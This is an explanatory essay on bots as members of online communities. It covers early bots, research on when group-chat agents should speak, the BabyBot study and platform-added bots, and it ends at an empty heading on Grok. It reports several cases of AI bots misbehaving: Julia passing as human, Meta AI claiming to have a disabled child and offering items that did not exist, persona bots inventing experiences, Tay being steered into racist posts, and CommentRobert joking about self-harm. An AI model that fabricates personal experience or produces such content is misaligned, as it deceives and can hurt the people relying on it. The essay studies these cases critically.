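# Bots as Members of Online Communities, and How Communities Respond to Them

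## What it means for a bot to be a member of an online community

A bot is an account or program that posts or acts automatically, whether it follows fixed rules or runs on an AI model. A simple example is an account that opens a "what are you reading?" thread every Monday in a book forum. Other bots act more like human members. They greet newcomers, answer questions, make jokes, pass on gossip and argue about politics in forums and chat channels where nearly everyone else is human. Programmers have put such bots into online groups since at least 1984. Members have grown fond of some of them and demanded the removal of others.

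The word "bot" has so many uses that figures about bots often mislead. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found it applied to programs that index web pages, computers hijacked by malware, chat programs and automated Twitter accounts. Writers on social media often open with the estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but it mostly counts programs that fetch and index pages and never talk to anyone.

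For communities, the more useful term is social bot, a bot that posts, replies, follows and befriends like an ordinary user of a social platform. An automated Twitter account that shares headlines around the clock and follows people back is a common example. Researchers disagree about how closely a bot must imitate humans to count as one. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reserves the term for bots that try to imitate humans to a large degree, which excludes crude spam accounts. In *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016) prefer "automated social actor" and include both simple news feeds and programs that try to pass for people. The broader definition suits communities better because a bot can act like a member without hiding that it is a bot.

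A disclosed bot is one that other members can see is a bot, by its name, a label or its own statement. TranscriberBot, which transcribes speech for viewers on the live-streaming site Twitch, is disclosed by its name alone. An undisclosed bot passes for a person, or its operator hides the automation. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) gives the example of the social bots on Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The operator is the person or organisation that sets a bot running and can stop it, such as a hobbyist who runs a joke-telling bot from a home computer. A moderator is a member, usually a volunteer, who enforces a community's rules, for instance by deleting advertisements from a neighbourhood Facebook group. (Older chat systems muddle the two words: a "channel operator" there is a person with powers over the channel, so something close to a moderator.)

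A forum or chat channel can be more or less of a community. Amy Bruckman argues in *Are Online "Communities" Really Communities?* that some groups are better examples of a community than others, just as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The better examples are closer to what people picture when they think of a community, which for many Americans is a small town or a congregation. Her example is a website for owners of Mini Cooper cars. A woman whose premature grandson was dying told the people there at three in the morning, before she told anyone else, and their cards and flowers reached her daughter in hospital before anything from friends or family.

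Mutual support of that sort is one mark of a community. Another is having regulars, whom newcomers watch to learn how to behave. Bruckman takes this idea from the sociologist Ray Oldenburg, who spent years observing cafés and bars. Oldenburg also noticed that a regular who brings a guest is welcomed more warmly than a stranger who walks in alone. Some bots are likewise brought in by a regular, while others arrive on their own.

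### Bots that talk to one person, to everyone, or with a group

Most conversational agents, bots that read what people write and answer in ordinary language, have never been in a position to join a group. *Beyond Dyadic Interactions* (Seering, Luria, et al., 2019) sorts these agents by whom they talk to. A one-to-one, or "dyadic", bot holds a private conversation with a single user, as customer service bots do, though it may hold thousands of these conversations at once. A broadcasting bot sends messages that many people see but takes no part in a conversation among them. One such bot used census data to post short, anonymous biographies of Americans on Twitter. A multiparty bot takes part in a conversation with several people.

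Seering and colleagues applied the scheme to 104 research papers from an index of computing literature, and then to 130 bots that people were using or had recently used.

| Kind of bot | Research papers (104) | Bots in use (130) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 91 | 103 |
| Broadcasting | 6 | 14 |
| Multiparty | 6 | 13 |

The first column adds up to 103 because one paper did not limit itself to any kind of bot. The second column is a poor guide to how common each kind was, because the team was collecting types of bot and counted a type with ten thousand copies the same as a type with one. The team stopped when four researchers could find nothing meaningfully new in an hour of searching. It advises caution about these proportions.

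One borderline case is a bot that lived in group channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, and posted an insult whenever somebody mentioned Donald Trump. Although the bot was always present, Seering and colleagues counted it as broadcasting because it posted to everyone and never entered into an exchange. In the research literature, they found no bot that its designers had meant to be a member of a community rather than a tool to support one.

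That was before large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write fluent replies to almost anything. In 2019, bots typically waited for a command or a keyword. The paper describes knowing when to speak in a group without such a cue as a serious technical barrier.

They then came up with ideas for group bots and sorted them into seven social roles, from clown to authority figure. The exercise led them to three questions for anyone who wants a bot to belong to a community.

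- *Does the bot become recognised as a legitimate participant?* The members decide this, and even very similar communities have different standards, so a bot that one group accepts may fail next door. A bot that disappoints people risks being, in their eyes, a broken tool.
- *Does it contribute meaningfully to the development of the community?* Running a quiz or fetching a fact does not suffice. Seering and colleagues have in mind a bot that affects how the group and its identity develop, perhaps by introducing people to one another, perhaps only by being so awkward that members have to work out together what to do about it.
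- *Does its role change over time?* Human members earn trust and take on duties. A bot that set rules on its first day would have no standing to do so, whereas one that had spent months winning people over might.

These are designers' questions that came out of brainstorming, and the paper did not test them on an actual community. They also leave out whether members know the bot is a bot, which matters a great deal in practice. A bot that convincingly posed as a human could win recognition, contribute and rise to a position of trust, and so pass on all three counts.

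### From Usenet to AI agents

An early case was Mark V. Shaney, an account that began posting in 1984 to net.singles, a group about dating and relationships on Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web. Bruce Ellis wrote the program behind the account at Bell Labs with his colleague Rob Pike, from an idea by Don Mitchell. Dewdney (1989) explained the method in a *Scientific American* column. The program recorded which words followed each pair of words in other people's posts, and how often. To write, it repeatedly added a word chosen at random in proportion to how often it had followed the last two words of the text. The name is a pun on "Markov chain", the mathematical term for a sequence built this way. About half the sentences were grammatical, including "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt."

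Some readers suspected satire and demanded that someone "pull the plug", while others asked, with some admiration, whether this was a secret AI project. Dewdney could only guess that a few took Mark for a real and very troubled person. Better evidence comes from *Mark V Shaney* (Pike, 2025), a message to a mailing list on computing history. Pike recalled that some net.singles regulars who were planning a dinner at a conference asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join them. Pike was writing about forty years later, and the question may have been half a joke, but even so, people were treating the account as one of the regulars.

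Bots in text-based game worlds had more to offer. In a MUD (multi-user dungeon), players typed commands to walk through rooms, handle objects and talk to whoever else was there. Julia, a bot that Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University had been running in these worlds since January 1990, logged in over the network exactly as a human player did. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how Julia mapped 1,605 rooms of one MUD and gave directions to anyone who asked. It also carried messages to players who were offline, and at one count was holding 144 of them for 98 people. It handed out coins to new players and repeated things it had overheard. Its method of conversation was crude. It looked for strings of characters in what people typed and returned a reply that Mauldin had written for that pattern. Julia mostly kept quiet unless someone addressed it, and Foner remarked that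 bots without such manners were soon scrapped, while ill-mannered human players were harder to get rid of.

Mauldin had also built Julia to pass as human. When someone asked whether it was human, it might answer "Is the Pope Polish?" One young man courted it for 13 days, and Mauldin later told Time that the man had mistaken its brush-offs for coyness.

The fullest early reaction is in *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, a chapter of the same paper, where Foner interviews a player he calls Lara. She was a student who hoped to teach young children, and she had met Julia a few days earlier. She took Julia for a dull hockey fan who, oddly, had never heard of the Stanley Cup. She tried to be patient and wondered whether this person had a disability. She realised Julia was a bot when the same questions kept coming up. She said she felt frightened, giddy and proud,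 among other things, and she tested Julia on one subject after another to prove to herself that she was superior to a machine. When Foner asked how she would feel about a bot too good to detect, she used words such as "hollow" and "fake". She said she would want to know whether the person she was talking to was "REAL", because she would not try to be a true friend to something that could not feel for her. Foner's interest in Julia had probably put Lara on the alert, so her case does not show how long an unprompted newcomer would have taken to notice.

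Players who knew Julia was a bot behaved differently from those who didn't. A newcomer whom Foner had told about Julia reported that about half the players she met in her first two or three hours went out of their way to warn her that it was a bot. Another player, an experienced programmer who knew what Julia was, told Foner that she missed it when Mauldin took it offline for months of maintenance. Some players therefore recognized Julia and valued its contribution while knowing it was a bot, though others in the same rooms did not know.

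On Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of live text channels that spread in the same years, bots were closer to caretakers. Robey Pointer wrote Eggdrop in December 1993 to protect one channel from takeovers, in which outsiders seized control of a channel. Because the bot never logged off, it could hold the channel open and restore trusted users' powers over it when they returned. It could also greet people and warn those who misbehaved. Administrators of the larger IRC networks still often disliked bots, because other people used them to advertise pornography or carry out takeovers. Usenet had a similar problem in 1994, when an account under the name Serdar Argic answered threads that mentioned Turkey with denials of the Armenian genocide, at more than a hundred posts a day.

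After 2000 the same kinds of bot moved to much larger sites. Wikipedia's editors ran bots that undid vandalism and took over routine editing. Users of Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, requested custom bots to post scheduled notices or reply to certain words with a joke. Twitter, founded in 2006, gave programmers open access and encouraged them to automate, so automated accounts for art, news, spam and politics multiplied there. Abokhodair and colleagues followed a group of 130 accounts that pushed material on the Syrian civil war in 2012. The core accounts averaged over 1,600 tweets a week, and the group ran for 35 weeks before Twitter suspended it. About 15 of the accounts may have belonged to real people who passed on the group's messages without knowing their source.

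With LLMs, bot makers no longer have to foresee what people will type, as Mauldin did when he built Julia. LLMs also made possible AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, such as posting or submitting code, without a person approving each one. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) links early bots to AI agents through Rob Pike. In December 2025 he was publicly furious with AI Village, a project that runs such agents on the open internet, and the post notes that he had helped build one of the first systems of the kind.

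### Labelled or hidden, invited or uninvited

Two distinctions are more useful than the technology for classifying these cases. One is whether a bot is labelled or hidden. Eggdrop was effectively labelled, and the Syrian accounts were hidden. Julia fell in between. It dodged questions about whether it was a bot, but regulars knew and told some newcomers. A bot can therefore be disclosed to some members and hidden from others.

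The other is whether anyone with standing in the community asked for the bot. Pointer installed Eggdrop to look after a channel, and a streamer who adds a caption bot does so for the viewers. Nobody in the Usenet groups had asked for Serdar Argic, and nobody had asked for the spam bots that, according to a study cited in *Even Good Bots Fight*, sent a quarter of all messages on Yahoo's chat service over three months in 2007. A bot can be open about what it is and still be uninvited, like a Reddit bot with "bot" in its name that answers a keyword in every forum it can reach. Invitation matters most where a group has a boundary and someone to guard it, as a subreddit, a Twitch channel or a Slack team does. On an open network such as Twitter, the company that runs the platform, rather than any group of members, decides who may post.

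## How a bot follows a conversation, decides when to speak and writes its message

Suppose a gardening group on Discord, a chat service where members run their own servers, has three bots. One follows a rule to post tonight's forecast when somebody types "/frost". Another, made for fun, builds sentences from members' old messages. The third runs on an LLM and can reply to anything. All three have to get into the channel, read it, decide when to speak, write a message, check it and post it, but they do these steps differently and go wrong in different ways.

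### Getting in and reading the thread

Most bots connect through an API, an interface that lets programs read and post directly. The platform controls what comes through it. On Discord, a bot without special permission can see that a message has arrived, but the text is blank unless the message mentions the bot, replies to it or is sent to it privately, as Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent* explains. This doesn't affect the frost bot, because members call it by command. The other two need to read everything, so their operator has to ask for access. Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review* warns applicants that "My bot needs message content" is no justification, and gives scanning for phishing links as a better one. Access is presumably harder to justify for a bot that only chats about tomatoes.

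The *Developer Agreement* of X, formerly Twitter, requires bots to use the official API, carry a label and give people an easy way to opt out. Reddit has shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of automated accounts since 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

The frost bot checks each message for its command and then discards it. The recombining bot adds the words to its records of which word follows which, so it keeps members' phrasing but doesn't record who said what to whom. The LLM bot reads the thread itself, usually just the recent messages. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow group chats through a window of eight messages. In a busy channel, eight messages may cover less than a minute, so a bot with that window that reads "did yours survive?" may be unable to tell that the question is about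 dahlias.

The conversation can also move on while the bot is writing. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an LLM agent for online party games. Messages that players posted while the agent was composing its own had no effect on what it wrote.

### Deciding whether to speak

The easiest way to decide when a bot speaks is to let members summon it with a command or a mention. *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM characters that the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu put into group chats, where members call on them with an "@" tag. In a controlled comparison, the agents raised the number of messages by 28.8%, though the paper does not make clear whether that includes the agents' own posts. A summoned bot rarely interrupts anyone, but it can't help members who don't know they need to ask, such as a newcomer about to plant out tomatoes on the night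 of a frost.

A keyword bot might catch that newcomer by watching for "tomatoes" and "tonight", but it would also reply to someone planning to make tomato soup tonight. Timers suit recurring posts, such as a weekly thread, but they are a crude way to join a conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), each AI agent checked its group chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, up to three messages in a row. That is more than one message a minute on average, regardless of what people are talking about.

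The remaining option is to have a model judge each message. Eckhaus and colleagues prompt an LLM to decide whether to post now and, only if it decides to, prompt it again to write the message. The first prompt encourages the agent to say more if it has sent less than an equal share of the messages, and to hold back otherwise. They tested this in 21 games of Mafia, in which players debate who among them secretly belongs to the mafia and vote out suspects. The agent sent 4.3 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.5 for a human player. An equal share is a sensible target in a game where silence looks suspicious, but a helper bot in a gardening channel has no set share to aim for and still has to choose when to speak.

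Those moments are much harder to find in a group than in a one-to-one chat, where each side's turn comes when the other has finished. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, studied multi-person chat logs in which only about 5% of messages addressed a particular person and the rest were open to anyone. They asked several models to name the next speaker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 70% of the time after a message to a particular person, but only 12% of the time after an open message, no better than guessing. When the team trained an older model to answer "anyone" after open messages, instead of a name, its overall accuracy reached 81%. So a model can recognise that anyone may speak next, but it cannot tell from the transcript who will, since that depends on who has something to say.

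Pauses in speech can help an agent tell when a speaker's turn has ended. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that a text chat has no end of a turn to detect, because every message is complete when it appears. The agent therefore has to decide at every moment whether to contribute.

### What a small error rate does to a busy channel

Say the gardening channel gets 1,000 messages a day, and 20 of them need an answer from the LLM bot. The bot judges every message and wrongly replies to 5% of the other 980, or 49 messages. Even if it answers all 20 requests, 49 of its 69 posts are unwanted. To cut the unwanted posts to 20, it would need an error rate of about 2%. For nine out of ten of its posts to be welcome, it would need a rate of about 0.2%.

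Nama and colleagues had an LLM write 16,000 group conversations, each with an AI participant that was to speak one to three times. They then trained other models, versions of Meta's Llama, to decide at every turn whether to speak. Their best model spoke at 5.0% of the turns where it should have kept quiet and missed 48.8% of the turns that called for a reply. The table applies these models' error rates to the gardening channel.

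| Model | Unwanted posts (980 chances) | Wanted replies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 716 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the conversations | 43 | 10 |
| Same model, trained further to miss fewer replies | 222 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on the conversations (best overall) | 49 | 10 |

Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but every row of the table has more unwanted posts than wanted ones. The projection is rough because conversations written by an LLM are probably tidier than real ones, and about one turn in seven in these conversations called for the AI to speak, compared with one in fifty in the gardening channel.

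*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and much newer models. The researchers had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about a research question or a plan such as a weekend trip. Afterwards the participants wrote messages that would have helped, for example one about hotel prices. Each participant then marked the best turn for a message and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers gave each message to 15 models and replayed the chat one turn at a time, asking at every turn whether to post it now. A model could not reverse a decision to post.

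The models chose a turn that at least one participant had marked as best in 57.8% of cases when they could see the whole conversation first, and in 19.0% when they had to decide live. When deciding live, they posted before any participant's acceptable stretch had begun in 46.4% of cases, and after every stretch had ended in only 1.0%. Letting them see the next five turns raised the 19.0% to just 22.4%.

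People find this hard too. When 56 online workers who had not been in the chats did the live task, they hit a best turn 23.7% of the time and came in too early 39.7% of the time. The average model did slightly worse, while the best model, a version of Google's Gemini, reached 32.8%. The chats' own participants all agreed on the best turn for only 30% of the messages, though they shared at least one acceptable turn for 77%. The participants chose these turns with hindsight, so a low score does not prove that a live interruption would have hurt the discussion.

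The models spoke too early partly because they had many chances to, as in the gardening channel. Participants tended to place messages about halfway through, and a typical chat ran to 52 turns, so a model had some 25 chances to speak too soon. If it had an independent 3% chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each one, it would post early in about half of chats. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues had a separate model classify it and found that in 92.8% of the justifications for posting, the models argued only that the message fitted the current topic. In 0.14%, they considered waiting for a better moment.

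Models are similarly quick to intervene when the job is to keep a discussion friendly and on track. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, showed excerpts of six comments to ten experts in computational social science and to six openly available LLMs, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the experts thought most excerpts needed no intervention. The models recommended stepping in far more often, usually to encourage someone. In 36 cases no expert agreed with the majority of the models, and the most extreme of these were excerpts in which people told stories rather than argued. The models were old by 2026 standards. In another test, which asked them to predict where a real facilitator had spoken, some of them almost never predicted that one had.

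### How much talking do people want?

Liu and colleagues tried to give a bot something like a person's reasons for speaking. They had 24 people review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or held back. Relevance came up most often, but people also mentioned leaving room for others. The resulting bot reacts to every new message and to every ten-second silence. It drafts a few possible remarks, has an LLM list reasons for and against making each one, and rates each remark from 1 to 5. The score rises gradually the longer the bot has been quiet. When anyone may speak next, the bot posts its top remark if the score clears a threshold that the operator sets.

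Twelve people then chatted in pairs with three versions of this bot on Slack. Six preferred the version that contributed actively but with some restraint, four preferred the one that talked non-stop, and two preferred the one that spoke only when its score was high. Seven named the quiet version as the worst. Participants complained that the talkative version spoke over people and brought in irrelevant topics. The study is small, and a silent member stands out more in a chat among three than among hundreds, but it does show that a bot can also speak too little.

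Other designers let the group choose how forward the bot is. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setting for Koala, an LLM agent for brainstorming on Slack. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that people preferred working with Koala but felt overwhelmed by its unprompted contributions. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would decide when to respond in groups where people could invite up to twenty others. Members could always get an answer by naming it. OpenAI stopped new group chats on 9 July 2026. Its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplifying the product as the reason and does not mention the timing of ChatGPT's replies.

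### Producing the text

The frost bot fills a number into a sentence that its operator wrote. Julia, the MUD bot, worked much the same way, with a larger stock of sentences. Bots that reuse members' words need no stock. Some of the chatroom bots in a classification that Seering and colleagues cite imitated other users in order to seem more human. The recombining bot in the gardening group goes a step further and builds new sentences with a Markov chain, the method behind Mark V. Shaney. Suppose it has read three messages:

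- my cat loves the garden
- my neighbour hates the cat
- the cat sleeps in the garden

It counts which word came after which.

| After this word | came these words |
|---|---|
| (start of message) | my 2, the 1 |
| my | cat 1, neighbour 1 |
| the | cat 2, garden 2 |
| cat | loves 1, sleeps 1, (end) 1 |
| neighbour | hates 1 |
| loves, hates, in | the (1 each) |
| sleeps | in 1 |
| garden | (end) 2 |

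To write, the bot starts at the top of the table and follows the odds. It picks "my" with a chance of two in three, then "neighbour" with a chance of one in two. "Hates" and "the" follow automatically. Then it picks "garden", again with a chance of one in two, and the message ends. The result is "my neighbour hates the garden", which had a one in six chance of being produced. Nobody wrote it, and it may well be untrue. The same table can produce "my cat loves the cat sleeps in the garden", because each word depends only on the one before.

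Mark V. Shaney chose each word by looking at the previous two. It could not have written that the neighbour hates the garden from these three messages, because "hates the" is followed only by "cat" in them. Looking back at more words makes the sentences smoother, but the bot then copies longer passages word for word unless it has far more text to draw on.

An LLM also writes piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations, but it calculates the probabilities from everything in its input instead of looking up the last word or two in a table. That input can run to thousands of words and include the thread, a member's question and the operator's instructions. This lets the LLM answer the question the member asked.

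The operator can add a memory, a store of notes outside the thread. The bot that Liu and colleagues built searches its notes for those closest in meaning to the latest message. It gives a note less weight the longer the note goes unused, and half as much after about 14 steps. The operator can also write a persona, a description that goes into the input each time so that the bot keeps the same name and manner from day to day. Further training can help the bot stay in character. Meng and colleagues trained a model on some 33,000 samples of group chat, and its score for keeping to its role, as judged by another LLM, rose from 4.33 to 4.79 out of 5.

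A persona also encourages a bot to invent experiences. In an example conversation from Liu and colleagues, someone mentions trying yoga for the first time, and the AI replies that it loves yoga too and is a yoga instructor. The researchers present this as a success because the remark is relevant and well timed. In the *Socially fluent AI* experiment, the instructions required agents to refer to everyday human experiences in at least a fifth of their messages. In a gardening group, where members rely on each other's reports of what kept the slugs away, an invented experience is false evidence, however well it fits the conversation.

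### Checking and posting

The frost bot needs little checking, since its operator wrote every word except the number. The recombining bot will repeat whatever members type, including abuse. A list of banned words stops slurs but lets through nasty sentences made of harmless words, like the one about the neighbour.

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter and advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours users had it posting racist messages and praise of Hitler, in part by telling it to repeat what they said. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and apologised, explaining that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Most LLM bots today do not retrain themselves while they chat, which removes part of this risk. But members' messages still go into the input, so a hostile member can still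 try to steer what the bot writes.

The Xiaohongshu system therefore checks each reply before posting it. Software corrects errors of grammar and meaning, and if the reply still isn't good enough, the LLM writes another. A person can check the replies instead, as the University of Zurich researchers who ran the secret experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview said they did, but this is slow when a bot posts all day.

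Wang and colleagues suggest that, in a chat with threads, a bot could wait to see where the conversation goes and then attach its reply to the earlier message it answers. Once a message is posted, any other bot in the channel may read it. When two agents in the *Socially fluent AI* experiment tried to post at the same moment, the software picked one at random and held the other back for ten seconds.

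## Openly labelled bots: why some are adopted and others resented

A bot that everyone can see is a bot has to give members some other reason to put up with it. The seven roles that Seering and colleagues proposed in 2019 are guesses at what that reason might be. Each came with an imagined bot:

- *Antagonist*: tells offensive jokes, so that members have to work out what they will tolerate.
- *Archivist*: posts comic obituaries of people whom the moderators have banned.
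- *Authority figure*: announces a new rule every morning and punishes anyone who breaks it.
- *Dependent*: makes every beginner's mistake, so that others can learn from the corrections.
- *Clown*: awards members yearbook-style titles and argues with them about who deserves what.
- *Social organiser*: introduces people in one channel to people in another who share their interests.
- *Storyteller*: two bots in separate channels act out a secret romance that members can help along.

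An earlier draft of the list included a bot that acts like any regular user, but the team left that idea to later developers because of the timing problem. Most of the remaining roles allow a bot to be odd, since people don't expect a clown or a beginner to talk like everyone else.

Nightbot posts notices, runs small games and does simple moderation in Twitch channels. On Discord, MEE6 welcomes newcomers, Mudae runs a game of collecting anime characters, and Gnar plays music and holds votes. Members mostly treat such bots as tools, but Seering and colleagues report that TranscriberBot, a captioning bot, became a prominent member of several Twitch communities. This was partly because people grew fond of its mistakes with their specialist vocabulary.

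### BabyBot

In the summer of 2019, the same researchers tested the dependent role with BabyBot, which they designed as a child learning to talk and ran for three weeks in one Twitch channel (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2020, *It Takes a Village*). They thought Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, had failed because it was meant to learn from Twitter at large. In their view, a bot that picks up its vocabulary from other people should, like a child, do so in a small group with established norms.

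The researchers chose the channel of a man who had been streaming since 2015, three or four nights a week, usually to between 10 and 30 viewers at a time. Most of the regulars knew each other, at least online. The lead researcher got the streamer's consent early and spent time watching how the community behaved. A notice in the chat announced the bot when it arrived, and every half hour the chat showed a link to a page that described the bot and let people opt out. The bot ignored messages from anyone who did.

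BabyBot "grew up" over ten streaming sessions, and the way it answered people changed with its age.

| Phase | Sessions | Reply when someone addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 3 | A gurgle, a face made of typed characters, or both |
| Toddler | 2 | A face with single words, short phrases or Twitch emoticons |
| Adolescent | 2 | Sentences |
| Teenager | 3 | Longer sentences |

The bot also started activities of its own. In its "hungry" state, members could type "!feed" and the name of a food, and the bot reacted with more satisfaction the more syllables the name had. Nobody worked this out. One member pretended to be offended when the bot turned down a pie, which scored low because the word has one syllable. In other states, members could sing to the bot, hold it or wake it up.

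The program decided at random when to begin an activity. It made a random draw every two seconds, at first with a 0.0017 chance of starting a new activity, so the average wait was just under 20 minutes. As the bot aged, the team replaced the activities with lighter ones, such as a single question, and gradually raised the chance to 0.0067, which cut the average wait to about five minutes. Individual waits would vary widely. If the draws were independent, the bot at the lower setting would go a full 20 minutes without a new activity about 36% of the time and start one within two minutes about 10% of the time.

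From the toddler phase on, BabyBot built its sentences with a Markov chain, the method of Mark V. Shaney, using only messages posted in this channel during the study. The team expected it to have very little material when it began to speak, at most one or two thousand sentences. The program skipped any message that contained a word on a banned list, and the researchers could remove others by hand. One of them watched the bot whenever it ran, ready to shut it down, but this was never necessary.

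Over the three weeks, 46 people sent 5,716 messages. The bot posted 1,154, about one in six of all messages in the channel. Roughly 600 of its posts (52%) were unprompted, or about one every three minutes, and the rest were responses to people. Eighteen people addressed the bot, in a total of 550 messages, and the other 28 never did.

The bot made 600 unprompted posts, many of them nonsense, but members ignored the ones that made no sense and played with the ones that nearly did. The researchers had worried that so many posts would annoy people, as the example of the busy gardening channel would suggest. After a conversation about a blood-related feature of the game on stream, the bot's recycled phrases led people to call it "bloodthirsty" and "a virtual vampire". Twice it happened to post something that read as a jibe at the streamer's playing, which delighted him and everyone else.

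Members began by testing the bot. They asked what it was like, tried commands that didn't exist, and joked that they were training an AI to take over the world. Some were abusive. One typed that they were pouring scalding water on the bot, and another, frustrated, tried "!punch" and "!spank". Most of this happened when the bot failed to respond as people had hoped, and it faded over the three weeks. The researchers took it as lighthearted exploration.

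In much of the rest, members played at being the bot's parents. They competed to be the last to hold it and tried to win it over to their side in an argument about pizza toppings. One became notorious for feeding it vodka, and the others blamed that person for ruining it. Some set out to teach it manners, and members later told it to get a job in its teenage phase. When it began asking questions, people told off anyone who answered with a lie. Its questions about other members, such as "what is P4 like?", gave people a chance to compliment and joke about each other.

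Early in the adolescent phase, members discussed whether the name "BabyBot" still suited the bot. They talked about several names and the gendering of names in general, then chose PeteBot in a quick poll. Soon afterwards a regular paid $5 to give the bot a subscription to the channel, explaining that it would let PeteBot use the channel's own emoticons. But nearly all the regulars had subscriptions, mostly to show loyalty, and others welcomed PeteBot to the subscribers. People also began to include it when they said hello at the start of an evening.

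The team had originally hoped to make the bot's conversation as human as possible. They found that people thought it was more engaging when it said something coherent but strange than when it seemed like just another user. Members enjoyed working out what these messages might mean.

This is good evidence that a group can take to a labelled bot, but it comes from one channel that the researchers chose because it was small and friendly. Nobody there posted anything particularly racist, sexist or homophobic during the study, so the safeguards were barely tested, and researchers could not watch every bot in every channel. Two researchers judged the reactions from transcripts and recordings, without a comparison channel, and the team kept adjusting the bot between sessions. The novelty may also not have worn off in three weeks.

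Seering and colleagues made only modest claims for BabyBot when they assessed it against their three questions for a bot meant to belong to a community. Members treated BabyBot as a character and Nightbot as a tool, but never quite treated BabyBot as they treated one another. Its role changed from dependent to something closer to a peer. The researchers saw the least success in its contribution to the community's development, because the channel was already well established and changed little. Still, the streamer asked to keep the bot.

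### Bots that a platform added

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group of tens of thousands of New York City parents asked about the city's gifted programmes, hoping to hear from anyone with a "2e" child, one who is both gifted and disabled. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, replied that it had a 2e child too and described a particular school. It later apologised and said it had no "personal experiences or children". Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton, who studies how to audit algorithms, made the exchange public in a screenshot. 404 Media confirmed that the post was real and reported it in *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*. In a group near Boston for giving away unwanted things, Meta AI offered a "gently used" camera and a nearly new air conditioner, neither of which existed.

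According to Meta's help page at the time, the bot would reply in a group when somebody tagged it or when a question had gone unanswered for an hour. In a group that size, a question still unanswered after an hour is probably one that few members have the experience to answer, and a chatbot has no experience to draw on.

Casey Fiesler, who researches online communities and the ethics of AI, called the feature dystopian in The Conversation. She argued that people ask a group instead of a search engine because they want an answer from someone who has lived through it, or sympathy, or both. Fiesler has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask for help. She wrote that a chatbot claiming to know what that is like would be "borderline cruel". An LLM would do this, she explained, because the most likely reply to a question in a support group begins with somebody's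 own experience. In a group for giving things away, the most likely reply is an offer. The bot therefore behaved roughly as one would expect from its training, and Fiesler objects to putting it in a support group, though not to chatbots in every community.

Meta's software also had a version of the feature that people could choose to use. Friends planning a night out in a private chat could type "@MetaAI" and ask for cocktail bars (Fortune, 2024). Group administrators could turn off the uninvited replies, but nobody could remove Meta AI from the search bar.

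Uninvited bots continued to appear. In June 2025 the administrator of the group Ask Damien found an assistant named "Damien Fix" answering members' questions. Symonds (2025), in *Turn off Facebook Group AI*, complains that its answers were completely wrong and he had to keep deleting them, and that it also tried to start threads, which he had to reject. He reached the settings by adding a phrase to the end of the group's web address, then clicked past a page about the feature's benefits. In June 2026 Facebook added a tool that answers a user's query by searching public posts, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Meta adds new AI search tool on Facebook*. Bonk (2026), in *Facebook's new AI tools offer more of the same*, was unimpressed, but a tool like this at least responds to a question someone has asked and can draw on what people have written.

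Meta also created AI characters with fictional lives. Fortune (2023) described chatbots modelled on celebrities, which Meta promoted as having "personality, opinions, and interests", and raised the concern that children might confide in them one to one. Some of Meta's other characters had Instagram and Facebook profiles that posted pictures and captions like anyone else's. The profile of one, Liv, described a Black queer mother of two, beside a label stating that Meta managed the account with AI. When users noticed these profiles around the new year of 2025, many were angry or mocking, and some found they couldn't block them. Meta blamed a bug for the blocking problem and deleted the accounts.

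CommentRobert, on the Chinese platform Weibo, had a much warmer reception, although it was also uninvited. Weibo runs it openly as a bot. It comments on users' posts, apparently chosen at random, sometimes kindly and sometimes not. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, report that it had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025, and that over 390,000 people had joined the "Robert Victims Alliance", where they share screenshots of what it said to them. For example, it might respond to a user hoping to win tickets in a concert lottery by wishing that every city on their music map be "sold out".

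Chen and colleagues analysed 3,946 of these submissions from 2024. Some people called the bot by affectionate names such as "little radish head". Others were hurt or furious, usually because they took a comment as sarcastic or insincere. The researchers also used software to score the mood of the texts. Many people who had posted something sad or frustrated sounded more cheerful after the bot's comment, but some who had been cheerful sounded angry.

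The worst comments were inappropriate jokes. When a user complained that somebody had confiscated their blades, an earlier version of the bot jokingly suggested another way to self-harm. An automated checker gave the bot's comments low toxicity scores on average, but it often missed such jokes because they contained no abusive words. Over the year, the share of submissions about personal feelings fell, while the shares about fandom and entertainment held steady or rose. The sample contains only exchanges that users thought worth sharing, so it probably has a higher proportion of funny and upsetting comments than a typical user would see.

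### Grok, a bot that anyone can bring into a thread

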